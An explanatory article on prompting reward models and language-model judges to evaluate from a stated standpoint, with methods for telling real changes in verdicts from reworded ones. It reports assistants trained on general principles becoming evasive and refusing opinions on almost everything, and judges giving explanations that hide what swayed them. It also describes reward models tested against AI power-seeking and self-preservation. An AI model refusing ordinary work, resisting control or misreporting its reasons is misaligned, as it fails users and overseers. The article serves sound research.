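# Prompting reward models and language-model judges to evaluate from a stated standpoint

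## Reward models that read instructions, and the three standpoints

A reward model scores or ranks the responses of another model, usually a large language model. Developers use its output to train the other model or to choose among several responses. Classical reward models return only a number. Generative reward models first write an evaluation and then give a score, a ranking or a choice. They are themselves language models, so developers can steer them with instructions in ordinary words. A general language model can also be prompted to evaluate responses, and it is then called a language-model judge.

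Most such instructions describe qualities of a good response, such as brevity or accuracy. An instruction can also specify whom the response should be good for, such as the person who asked, everyone it affects, or some other party. It then gives the judge a standpoint, meaning whose interests, values and knowledge it should consider when evaluating a response. How much a new standpoint changes the judge's choices has to be tested, because the judge might make the same choice as before and only give new reasons for it.

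A tenant who has moved out asks a chatbot for a letter to recover the deposit. The tenant damaged the flat and wants the letter to leave that out. Response A is persuasive and omits the damage, while Response B is honest and mentions it. A reward model has to rank one above the other.

### One preference, learned from pairs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a language model's behaviour, human annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model on those choices. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them because there is too much text for annotators to read. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model ranks letters like A above letters like B, the chatbot will become more likely to leave out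 damage whenever a tenant asks.

To build a classical reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Call that number r(q, y), the reward for response y to prompt q. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links rewards to choices:

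$$P(A \succ B \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 3 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 103 and 101. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns against treating the result, a proxy built from comparisons, as an absolute measurement.

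Fitting a reward model discards the standpoint behind each choice. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two deposit letters, and 70 judge as the tenant would and choose A, while 30 think of the landlord and choose B. The reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in favour of A. The gap would be the same if all 100 took the tenant's side but each chose A only seven times in ten. Nobody can tell from the reward whether annotators disagreed about whose interests count or were merely unsure, and nobody can later recover the landlord's view alone from the model.

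The qualities behind each choice are lost in the same way. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the reward would ideally approximate a weighted sum of a response's qualities, with weights that match the annotators' own. But the training data record only the winner of each pair, so the model has to infer the weights from patterns across similar pairs. Sometimes it infers them badly and rewards length where annotators cared about accuracy. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome as rigid alignment to a "single, implicit" preference. In its example, a customer service chatbot should be brief and a research assistant should go into detail, so the same two responses should earn different rewards in the two settings. To get this from a classical reward model, a developer usually has to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

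### What goes into a judging prompt

A generative reward model receives its criteria when it judges. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a pairwise version in which the prompt contains fixed instructions, the user's original request and the two responses. The model writes a comparison and ends with a verdict, such as the letter A. Developers can use the (log) probability that the model assigned to that letter as the reward, so a more confident verdict gives a higher reward. Other systems ask the model to write numerical scores and use those directly. The prompt may also contain a whole list of responses. Ranking ten responses in pairs can take 45 calls to the model, while ranking them as a list takes one.

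Yu and colleagues write the task as a function S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle stating in natural language what should count as better, Q is the user's request, and X is a response. P is an additional input compared with r(q, y), so changing it can change the scores without retraining.

The prompt used by Yu and colleagues begins with a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes everything else, which tells the model to act as an evaluator. It instructs the model to put the principle above "typical general preferences" without endorsing harmful content, to use a scale from 1 (poor adherence, or contradiction of the principle) to 5 (perfect adherence and excellent quality), and to answer in a set format. The principle, the request and the responses follow. They gave the same system prompt to general models such as GPT-4.1 to use them as language-model judges.

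In the worked example, the principle calls for gentle teasing, and the request is for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The judge applies this principle, which is about tone, and gives a sober refusal that lists legal alternatives a score of 1. Two joking responses that steer away from theft score 5 and 4. A response that opens playfully and then starts listing the tools a thief would need scores 2, one point above the refusal.

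A rubric is longer than a principle. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, defines a rubric as a set of criteria written for a particular request, each covering one dimension of quality. The reward model receives the whole set along with the request and the two responses. Many rubrics also include weights or score levels. The table below shows where a principle, a rubric and a standpoint would each go in a prompt about the deposit letter.

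| Part of the prompt | What it supplies | Deposit letter |
|---|---|---|
| Role and task | The job | Compare two draft letters |
| Standpoint | Whose interests, values and knowledge count | Judge as the landlord would |
| Principle | What counts as better | Prefer the clearer letter |
| Rubric | Criteria, often with weights or levels | Clarity 50%, completeness 30%, tone 20% |
| Request | The user's own words | The tenant's message, including the wish to omit the damage |
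| Responses | The texts under judgment | A and B |
| Output format | The form of the verdict | Reasons, then A or B |

Real prompts are rarely organized this neatly. Yu and colleagues' prompt has no separate place for a standpoint, so a developer who wanted one would have to add it to the role line or the principle, or attach a description of a person to the request. An unconditioned judge, one with no stated standpoint, still has to weigh the tenant's money against the landlord's. It will do so according to whatever tendencies it acquired in training, so omitting the standpoint does not make it neutral.

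### User, impartial observer, third party

A judge taking the user's standpoint picks the response that gives the user what they want. A judge taking the impartial observer's standpoint gives equal weight to everyone the response affects, including the user. A judge taking a third party's standpoint evaluates responses by the interests and values of some other named person, group or bystander.

The contrast between the user and the impartial observer is much older than language models. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi said that each person has both personal and ethical preferences. Personal preferences may heavily favour oneself and one's close associates, while ethical preferences come from a serious effort to give everybody's interests the same weight. In the passage that *Utilitarian Social Choice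 and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) quotes, a person's utility function expresses "individual taste" and the same person's social welfare function expresses "individual values".

To make that effort concrete, Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose between social arrangements with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the argument to a short article of 1953 and find it again in the 1955 paper. If there are n people and the observer follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the best arrangement is the one with the highest average utility:

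$$W = \frac{1}{n}\,(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n)$$

In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi adds that the observer must assess each position by the tastes and attitudes of the person who holds it, not by his own. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, treats this as Harsanyi's difference from William Vickrey, the economist who had published a similar idea in 1945. Vickrey's observer imagines having another person's income while keeping his own preferences. A judge told to "imagine being the landlord" could apply either the landlord's preferences or its own, and its verdict might well depend on which it applied.

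In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that people sympathise by imagining how they would feel in someone else's circumstances. Real onlookers often misjudge because they know too little or have something to gain, so Smith's standard is a spectator who is well informed and impartial. A feeling deserves moral approval if and only if such a spectator would sympathise with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* stresses that this test covers the people affected by an action as well as those who act. It also notes that Smith refused to reduce morality to the greatest happiness of the greatest number. His spectator weighs motives and how well they fit the situation, without using a formula or adding up utilities.

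A prompt that asks only for impartiality thus leaves the judge to decide what impartiality means and which assumptions to add to it. Mongin distinguishes impartiality as ignorance of one's own place from impartiality as equal treatment, and argues that Harsanyi's theorem is not enough to derive the utilitarian average from impartiality. John Rawls started from a similar ignorance and concluded that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that what follows from not knowing who one is depends on further assumptions about risk and about comparing one person's welfare with another's.

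The third-party standpoint needs no philosophy of its own. It is Harsanyi's personal preferences again, held by somebody other than the user.

A standpoint is different from an attribute, which is a quality of the response itself, such as warmth, brevity or correctness. The 200 principles that Yu and colleagues wrote fall under content, structure, tone, logic and style, all of which describe the text and don't specify whose interests it should serve. Attributes and standpoints are easy to confuse because they can pick the same winner. "Prefer the more honest letter" and "judge as the landlord would" both favour response B, while "prefer the more persuasive letter" favours A, as the tenant does. With other letters, they can pick different winners. If a tenant has a true complaint about damp that the landlord ignored for a year, an honesty principle favours a letter that includes it, but the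 landlord may much prefer one that leaves it out.

### The deposit letter from each standpoint

On the tenant's present wish the answer is A, because it does what the tenant asked and makes the stronger case for the money.

The landlord, as a third party, favours B because it gives grounds for deducting the cost of the repair. Another third party, such as a flatmate who paid half the deposit, could favour A. The instruction therefore has to name the party, and may also have to specify what that party knows. The judge knows about the damage from the tenant's message, but a landlord who has not yet inspected the flat does not, and would see A only as a courteous and complete letter. B wins from the landlord's standpoint if the judge combines the landlord's interests with its own knowledge. If the judge instead used only what the landlord knows, it would have much less reason to object to A.

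The impartial observer will usually favour B, but for different reasons in Harsanyi's version and Smith's. Suppose the repair costs 300 and letter A would keep the landlord from claiming it. The tenant then gains 300 at the landlord's expense. Harsanyi's average stays the same if the money is worth the same to both, and rises, favouring A, if the tenant is poorer and needs it more. But A also does other harm, which favours B. The two may quarrel if the damage comes to light, and landlords will stop believing honest letters from later tenants. Smith's spectator reaches B more directly, because someone who knew about the damage could sympathise with wanting the deposit back, but hardly with hiding the reason for a fair deduction.

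The user's standpoint is the hardest to define because, as Neuman notes, following a user's immediate instruction can violate their deeper interests. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences, which people show in their words and choices, from informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless medicine because he believes it is the best one. The man's informed preference is for the medicine that works.

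The tenant's informed preference depends on what the landlord can prove. If the landlord has dated photographs of the damage, a letter that omits it may ruin the tenant's credibility and delay the whole deposit, and a tenant who knew this would probably want B. If the landlord has no record, a tenant who has thought the matter through may still prefer A. The honest letter is therefore not always in the tenant's considered interest, and a judge that switches to B whenever a prompt mentions the tenant's "real interests" may be applying its own values instead of the tenant's.

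The economist Will Carrington Heath raised this difficulty against Harsanyi in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (1988). Heath argues that Peter cannot simply pretend to be Paul, since there may be a reasonable Paul and an unreasonable one. Peter must first decide which Paul to be, and he can only do so by his own standards. Harsanyi's reply, in effect, is to look for the person's own careful judgment. A drug addict who seeks medical help to stop has shown that his considered preference is to quit, even if he keeps giving in to the drug.

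A judge seldom has evidence of that kind. It has only one message, from a tenant who wants something left out of a letter. The prompt writer can partly make up for this by replacing "judge as the user" with a more exact instruction, such as "judge by what the tenant is asking for now" or "judge by what the tenant would want after learning what the landlord can prove". With the second wording, the prompt must also describe the landlord's evidence, or the judge has to guess what the informed tenant would know.

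## How to tell a different judgment from a reworded one

A judge prompted to rank letters about a rental deposit from the landlord's standpoint may keep its old ranking and change only the reasons it gives. Even if the ranking changes, it may not match the one real landlords would give. Telling these cases apart takes many pairs of responses, because judges change some verdicts for no good reason and are right to keep others.

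### Four outcomes

Write the judge as a function J that takes a standpoint s, a request q and responses y₁ to yₙ, and returns a verdict V and an explanation E:

$$(V, E) = J(s, q, y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

V can be a set of scores or a choice of one response. The test keeps the request and the responses fixed, changes s, and compares V and E before and after. This comparison has four outcomes to tell apart.

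| Outcome | What the new standpoint changes | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The explanation only | Verdicts change no more often than under a paraphrase, but explanations change more |
| Severity shift | The level of the scores | Scores rise or fall together and the ranking stays the same |
| Reordering without fidelity | The ranking, towards a stereotype | Verdicts change more often than under a paraphrase, but match real holders of the standpoint no better than an unconditioned judge does |
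| Reordering with fidelity | The ranking, towards what real holders choose | Verdicts change more often than under a paraphrase, and match real holders better than an unconditioned judge does |

A stereotyped landlord might always choose the letter that costs the tenant most. Real landlords may often prefer a friendly letter that avoids a dispute, but the only way to find out how often is to ask some. The outcomes can also occur together. For example, all the scores can fall while two responses swap places in the ranking.

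### Why a count of changed verdicts proves little

The obvious test is to count how many verdicts change with the standpoint. But verdicts also change when the standpoint stays the same and only the wording differs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, measured this by asking 14 language-model judges each question in two opposite forms, such as "is this text toxic?" and "is this text non-toxic?". A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. The items were 1,000 answers to check for truth, 1,000 texts to check for toxicity, 1,000 sentences to check for grammar, and 300 responses to check for usable help with a prohibited goal. The inconsistency rate is the share of items that get the same answer both times:

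$$\text{inconsistency} = p_{\text{yes,yes}} + p_{\text{no,no}}$$

A judge that answered at random would score 50%, and one that always answered no would score 100%. Exactly half of all answers should be yes, so the researchers also measured how far each judge's share of yes answers differed from half.

| Judges | Average inconsistency | Tilt towards yes (+) or no (−), in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5) | 5.7% to 7.6% | −0.6 to −1.4 |
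| LLaMA 3, 1 to 70 billion parameters | 7.9% to 66.3% | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 7.0% to 59.5% | −18.2 to +2.2 |

Larger models were mostly more consistent. LLaMA's inconsistency fell from 66% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 8 billion and 8% at 70 billion. The trend was less regular for Qwen, whose 14-billion model did worse than its 7-billion one because the larger model gave contradictory judgments on 71% of the toxicity items.

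Some of a judge's inconsistency under opposite wordings could be random variation between runs. To check, Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini identical prompts three times, and its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. Its inconsistency under opposite wordings was 5.7%, so about five points come from the wording. They checked only this judge, so the random share is unknown for the other 13.

Although none of these prompts changed whose interests counted, the steadiest judge still contradicted itself on about one item in 18. A developer who asks "would the tenant like this letter?" and then "would the landlord object to it?" may get two yeses from a judge that tends to answer yes, and mistake them for evidence that it can judge from both standpoints. The two prompts should therefore ask the same question and differ only in the standpoint. The output format should also stay the same, since changing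 it can change verdicts by itself.

### The noise floor

A fair test subtracts the changes that would have happened anyway. The simplest kind is disagreement between identical runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. If V⁽ʳ⁾ is the verdict on an item in run r, and there are R runs, the flip rate for that item is the share of pairs of runs that disagree:

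$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}} \sum_{r<r'} \mathbf{1}\left[V^{(r)} \neq V^{(r')}\right]$$

If a judge picks A in eight of ten runs and B in the other two, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, which is a flip rate of 36%.

Averaged over items, flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. This difference matters when testing standpoints because the pairs on which a tenant and a landlord would disagree may well be close calls for the judge. The noise floor therefore has to be measured with the same judge and the same kind of pairs as the test.

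How often a judge disagrees with itself on a repeated prompt is too low a baseline, because a prompt that states a new standpoint also changes the wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items in two equivalent wordings and repeated the prompts unchanged for comparison. Rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 5.7 when they checked facts. When they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, agreement fell by 18.1 points. Merging those ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the drop to 7.4, so a forced choice between two responses is a steadier test than a five-point scale.

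Let F(s, s′) be the share of pairs on which the verdict under standpoint s differs from the verdict under s′, and let s̃ be a paraphrase of s. The excess flip rate between the standpoints is then

$$\Delta(s,s') = F(s,s') - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(s,\tilde{s}) + F(s',\tilde{s}')\right]$$

Subtracting the rate at which a judge changes its verdicts between identical runs can change which judge looks worst. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*) had judges decide whether an AI agent had behaved safely under a written policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three human annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. GPT-5.4-mini looked very unstable because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts on a typical rewrite. But it also changed 6.8% when the policy stayed the same, so the excess was about 1 percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash changed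 1.1% of its verdicts between identical runs and had an excess of 7.6 points.

A small excess from an unsteady judge may hide a real shift. Suppose a judge chooses response A with probability p under one prompt and q under another. If the floor comes from repeating both prompts, the expected excess on that item is (p − q)², a special case of a formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues. A judge that goes from always choosing A to never choosing it adds the full 100 points, while one that goes from 90% to 60% adds only 9, although its preference has weakened a good deal. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

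### An invented example with 100 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge compares 100 pairs of deposit letters, first as the tenant and then as the landlord, and gives different verdicts on 30. Rewording either instruction changes 10 verdicts. Changing the standpoint therefore changes the verdict on 20 percentage points more of the pairs than rewording does. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 9 to 31 points, so noise is an unlikely explanation. If the tenant and landlord verdicts had differed on only 12 pairs, the difference would have been 2 points and the interval would have included zero.

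An excess of 20 shows that the instruction had an effect. To find out whether the effect was the intended one, people who know about renting sort the pairs before anyone sees the verdicts. In 40 pairs, the tenant's interests conflict with the landlord's, for example because one letter hides damage. In the other 60, both should prefer the same letter, for example because the alternative gives the wrong address.

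| | Conflict expected (40 pairs) | Agreement expected (60 pairs) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict differs between tenant and landlord | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Verdict differs under a paraphrase | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Excess | 20 | 0 | 20 |

All of the excess here is among the pairs where the judgment should change. If the 30 changes had split 12 and 18, the excess would have been larger among the pairs where it shouldn't. The landlord instruction would then have affected the judge, perhaps by making it stricter about tone, without making it follow the landlord's interests.

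Weng and colleagues sorted their cases in a similar way, using a dataset in which each case has both a strict and a lenient human label. They counted a case as clear when the two labels matched. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts they recorded were on clear cases where the policy had been reworded without changing its meaning, so no change in verdict was justified.

The last step is to ask landlords. Let H(i) be the letter that most of them choose in pair i, and let C be the set of pairs where the standpoints should conflict. Fidelity is the judge's rate of agreement with them:

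$$\text{fidelity}(s) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[V_i(s) = H(i)\right]$$

Suppose the judge, told to be the landlord, matches real landlords on 30 of the 40 conflict pairs, or 75%. An unconditioned judge matches them on 18, or 45%, so the instruction brought the judge much closer to real landlords. A typical landlord matches the majority of the others on 32, or 80%, so the judge agrees with landlords almost as often as they agree with each other. Together, these comparisons indicate reordering with fidelity. If the judge had matched landlords on only 18 pairs, the same 26 changed verdicts would have suggested a stereotype.

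Even a faithful reordering leaves open whether the judge noticed different attributes of the letters or gave the same ones different weights.

### Scores that fall together

A severity shift shows up in a judge's scores but not in its choices between two responses, because the winner stays the same. Suppose a judge gives three letters 8, 6 and 5 when judging as the tenant, and 7, 5 and 4 when judging as the landlord. Every score is one point lower from the landlord's standpoint, but the letters rank in the same order.

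Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If C is now the number of pairs of responses that both standpoints rank the same way, D is the number they rank in opposite ways, and there are n responses without ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The three letters form three pairs, and both sets of scores put each pair in the same order, so tau is 1. With the order unchanged and the average score down by 1, the difference is a severity shift. If the landlord's scores had been 6, 7 and 4, one pair would have reversed and tau would have been 1/3.

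A severity shift has no effect when a developer uses only the winner or the gaps between scores, which here are still 2 and 1. It matters when there is a pass mark. If letters need a 6 to pass, two pass from the tenant's standpoint and one from the landlord's. A severity shift can also create ties on a short scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 3, 2 and 1 may become 2, 1 and 1 because 1 is the lowest score available. Variants of tau correct for such ties.

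Researchers in educational testing have long separated strict examiners from weak essays with the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and model raters of summaries. For a single dimension of quality, it can be written

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - t_c$$

where θ is the quality of response i, ρ is the severity of rater r, and t is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one up. A developer can treat each standpoint as a separate rater. If one set of θ values fits the scores from both standpoints and only ρ differs, the result is a severity shift. If each standpoint needs its own θ values, the judge is valuing the responses differently.

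Judges can differ widely in severity even when theirscores correlate about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese-language student essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. These were different models under the same instructions, but a comparison of standpoints that reports only correlations would also miss differences in severity.

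Instructions about the judge's character can produce the same effect. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a short "strict grader" preamble pushed 14 of 17 matched exam-grading runs outside the range the paper counts as normal grading. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave students an average of 0 marks out of 35, which left no ranking of students to compare.

When verdicts are yes-or-no, the direction of the changes helps to identify a severity shift. Weng and colleagues switched five judges from a strict safety policy to a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of each judge's verdicts changed. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as a lower threshold should produce. A standpoint that reorders responses should usually produce changes in both directions, because some letters suit the landlord better and others suit the tenant better. *When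 Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) also sorts changed verdicts by direction, using each judge's verdict on the unaltered text as the baseline.

Weng and colleagues' figures are more favorable to the judges than their conclusion that judges respond to real policy changes and empty rewrites with "comparable strength". The largest excess from any kind of equivalent rewrite was 10.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge they tested, showed none. Judges of that quality can probably be used to test standpoints, provided that someone measures the floor.

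### When the verdict should stay the same

If a question has one right answer, a judge that gives the same verdict from every standpoint may be working correctly. For example, a landlord and a tenant have opposite interests in a deposit, but a letter that misstates the amount is inaccurate from either standpoint.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested judges under six personas on tasks such as deciding whether a solution is correct. Across the personas, results varied by only 0.08% for Qwen3-14B and 0.55% for Phi-4. The personas affected LLaMA-3.1-8B more. Its score fell by 10.2% under a "lenient" persona, which told it to give partial credit, because it began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. If flip rate had been the only test, these errors would have counted as evidence that LLaMA was responding to its instructions.

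A test should separate factual questions from contested ones, because a judge that gives the same answer from every standpoint may be ignoring the standpoint if the question is about euthanasia, but not necessarily if it is about the shape of the Earth. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), simulated users discussed 38 topics with 13 AI assistants, as supporters, opponents or neutral parties. When users asked directly for an opinion, the nine larger assistants all held that the Earth is round, whatever the user believed, but most of them sided with the user on euthanasia and online betting. When users argued their case instead of asking, the median share of topics on which an assistant mirrored the user rose from 50% to 79%, and some assistants gave way even on vaccines and evolution. This is indirect evidence about judges,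 since the assistants were in conversation and had not been told to adopt the user's standpoint.

Even a factual verdict may need to change if the standpoint includes the holder's beliefs. A judge told to predict which answer a flat-Earth believer currently prefers should pick the one that says the Earth is flat, but a judge told to serve that person's informed preference should not. The instruction has to specify which task the judge has before anyone can score the result.

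A judge can also be right to reach the same verdict from two standpoints for different reasons. A tenant and a landlord may both prefer the letter with an itemised list of costs, the tenant because it speeds up payment and the landlord because it is easy to check. Giving the same verdict with reworded reasons counts against a judge only on pairs where the standpoints should lead to different choices.

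### Why the written reasons are weak evidence

A judge's explanation doesn't reliably show whether it reasoned from the right standpoint, because explanations often leave out what moved the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned the dates. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found no mention of the labels either.

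Some judges did mention the dates. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. So a judge may still be swayed by an influence it mentions in its explanation.

A judge's explanations can also contradict each other, with each supporting whatever answer the judge gave. In one case that Hwang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 assessed a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered yes and listed specific design elements. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it also answered yes, explaining that the description was only general. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who read only that one.

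With standpoints, the likelier danger is an explanation that mentions an influence which had no effect. A judge told to be the landlord can easily fill a paragraph with the landlord's concerns and then choose the letter it would have chosen anyway. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a way to measure this. They showed judges misleading labels about which of two summaries came from a language model, kept only the cases where the verdict stayed the same, and measured how much the explanation changed. If S is the set of unchanged verdicts and **e** is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, the same measure applied to standpoints is

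$$\text{explanation drift} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1 - \cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i(s), \mathbf{e}_i(s')\big)}{2}$$

Drift is 0 when the embeddings of two explanations point in the same direction and rises towards 1 as they diverge. It also needs a noise floor, because a judge rarely writes the same paragraph twice, even under an identical prompt. If drift between the tenant's and landlord's explanations clearly exceeds drift between paraphrases, while the excess flip rate on the conflict pairs stays near zero, the judge has probably changed its wording but not its preference.

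## Reward models trained to follow a stated principle

A judge that changes its reasons but not its choices may never have learned to judge by an instruction. Several groups have trained reward models to follow principles written in ordinary language. These models should be the most likely to rank responses differently when the standpoint changes. There is fairly strong evidence that they follow principles about the text itself, such as its tone or accuracy, but little evidence that they follow principles about whose interests count.

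### Principles that only the labeller reads

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, was an early attempt to replace human preference labels with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. Instead, a language model, which they called the feedback model, labelled the responses. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, a conversation, one principle, and two possible responses marked A and B. The researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They used the results as training labels, so a slight preference for A could be recorded as 0.6 rather than 1.

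"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used a language model to choose which of two responses better fit a principle, drawn at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. It then trained a classical reward model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. This model scored responses during reinforcement learning, and crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone.

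The reward model's own input never included a principle. The model learned one preference blended from all 16, so changing a principle meant relabelling the data and retraining. Assistants trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, and report that behaviour seemed to improve.

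Three of the 16 principles mention a person or an audience. Under one, the better response is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. Under another, it is the one that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Both describe an ideal speaker, which is different from a standpoint, since a wise person might write a deposit letter that neither the tenant nor the landlord would choose. Under the third, the better response is the one least likely to offend "a socially-aware audience", so a third party's reaction counts, although politeness and pleasantness count too. The labels from all 16 principles went into one dataset, so it is impossible to tell from the finished reward model what any single principle contributed.

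### Judging by what is good for humanity

A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a real standpoint, with nine principles about the good of humanity. Two of them name an evaluator. One is about which response "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and the other refers to a person concerned only with promoting human welfare. The remaining seven concern the response itself, such as whether it poses less of a threat to humanity or implies that the AI puts humanity's good above its own interests.

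The aim was to find out whether such general principles could replace specific ones. For comparison, the researchers wrote four principles against each of five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity of its own. They then built training data in the following steps:

1. A language model wrote questions designed to bring out the traits.
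2. A fairly small model, with 6.4 billion parameters, answered each question twice. Larger models gave worse training data, possibly because their two answers were too alike.
3. A feedback model with 175 billion parameters chose between the answers, using one principle drawn at random.
4. A reward model learned from the feedback model's probabilities.

One reward model learned from labels based on the specific principles, and another from labels based on the good-for-humanity principles. Both used the same questions and answers, so any difference between the two models came from the principles. A third reward model learned from good-for-humanity labels on a more varied set of 97,706 questions.

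Each test question paired a harmless answer with a risky one. In one, the AI has to say whether it would claim that it should shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. On some traits, the good-for-humanity models nearly matched the one trained on specific principles. They did worst on self-identity, where they scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claim to an identity is less connected to the good of humanity. The general principles seemed to work on these traits only for reward models with 175 billion parameters.

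The comparison is well controlled, but it mostly tests whether a general instruction leads to the same verdicts as a specific one. Someone who loves humanity and someone who dislikes power-seeking AI should both reject the power-seeking answer. The exception is self-identity, where the two sets of principles led to noticeably different preferences. But the labels combine the two principles that name an evaluator with the seven that don't, so the evaluator's standpoint may have had little to do with the difference.

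The researchers also trained assistants with these rewards. An assistant whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons about helpfulness became as helpful as one trained with the original Constitutional AI principles, and nearly as harmless. An assistant whose reward model lacked the helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 training steps. Both assistants declined to give opinions on almost everything, including whether a country should welcome immigrants. A person who loves humanity might well have a view on immigration, so the refusals probably come more from the principles against an AI having interests of its own.

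Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to judge by what is good for humanity leaves the AI to decide what that means, and that its interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of its training data. Harsanyi's observer and Smith's spectator can disagree about a deposit letter even though both are impartial, and the nine principles do not specify which one to follow.

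### SALMON gives the reward model the principles

To change a principle without retraining, a developer needs a reward model that reads it. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built one, which they call an instructable reward model. Like Bai and colleagues, they began with a language model that compares two responses under one principle at a time. For a principle p, its preference is

$$d_p = \log P(A \mid p) - \log P(B \mid p)$$

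A positive value indicates a preference for response A. Each value is the average of two calculations, one for each order of the responses, because language models often favour an option based on its position.

Next they wrote an opposite for every principle. The principle for concision asks a response to convey the necessary information succinctly, and its opposite asks the response to avoid addressing the task directly. A training example for the reward model contains a request, the responses and a random handful of principles, some of them swapped for their opposites. The whole handful needs one label, and the principle with the largest gap decides it:

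$$p^* = \arg\max_p |d_p|, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } d_{p^*} > 0 \\ B & \text{if } d_{p^*} < 0 \end{cases}$$

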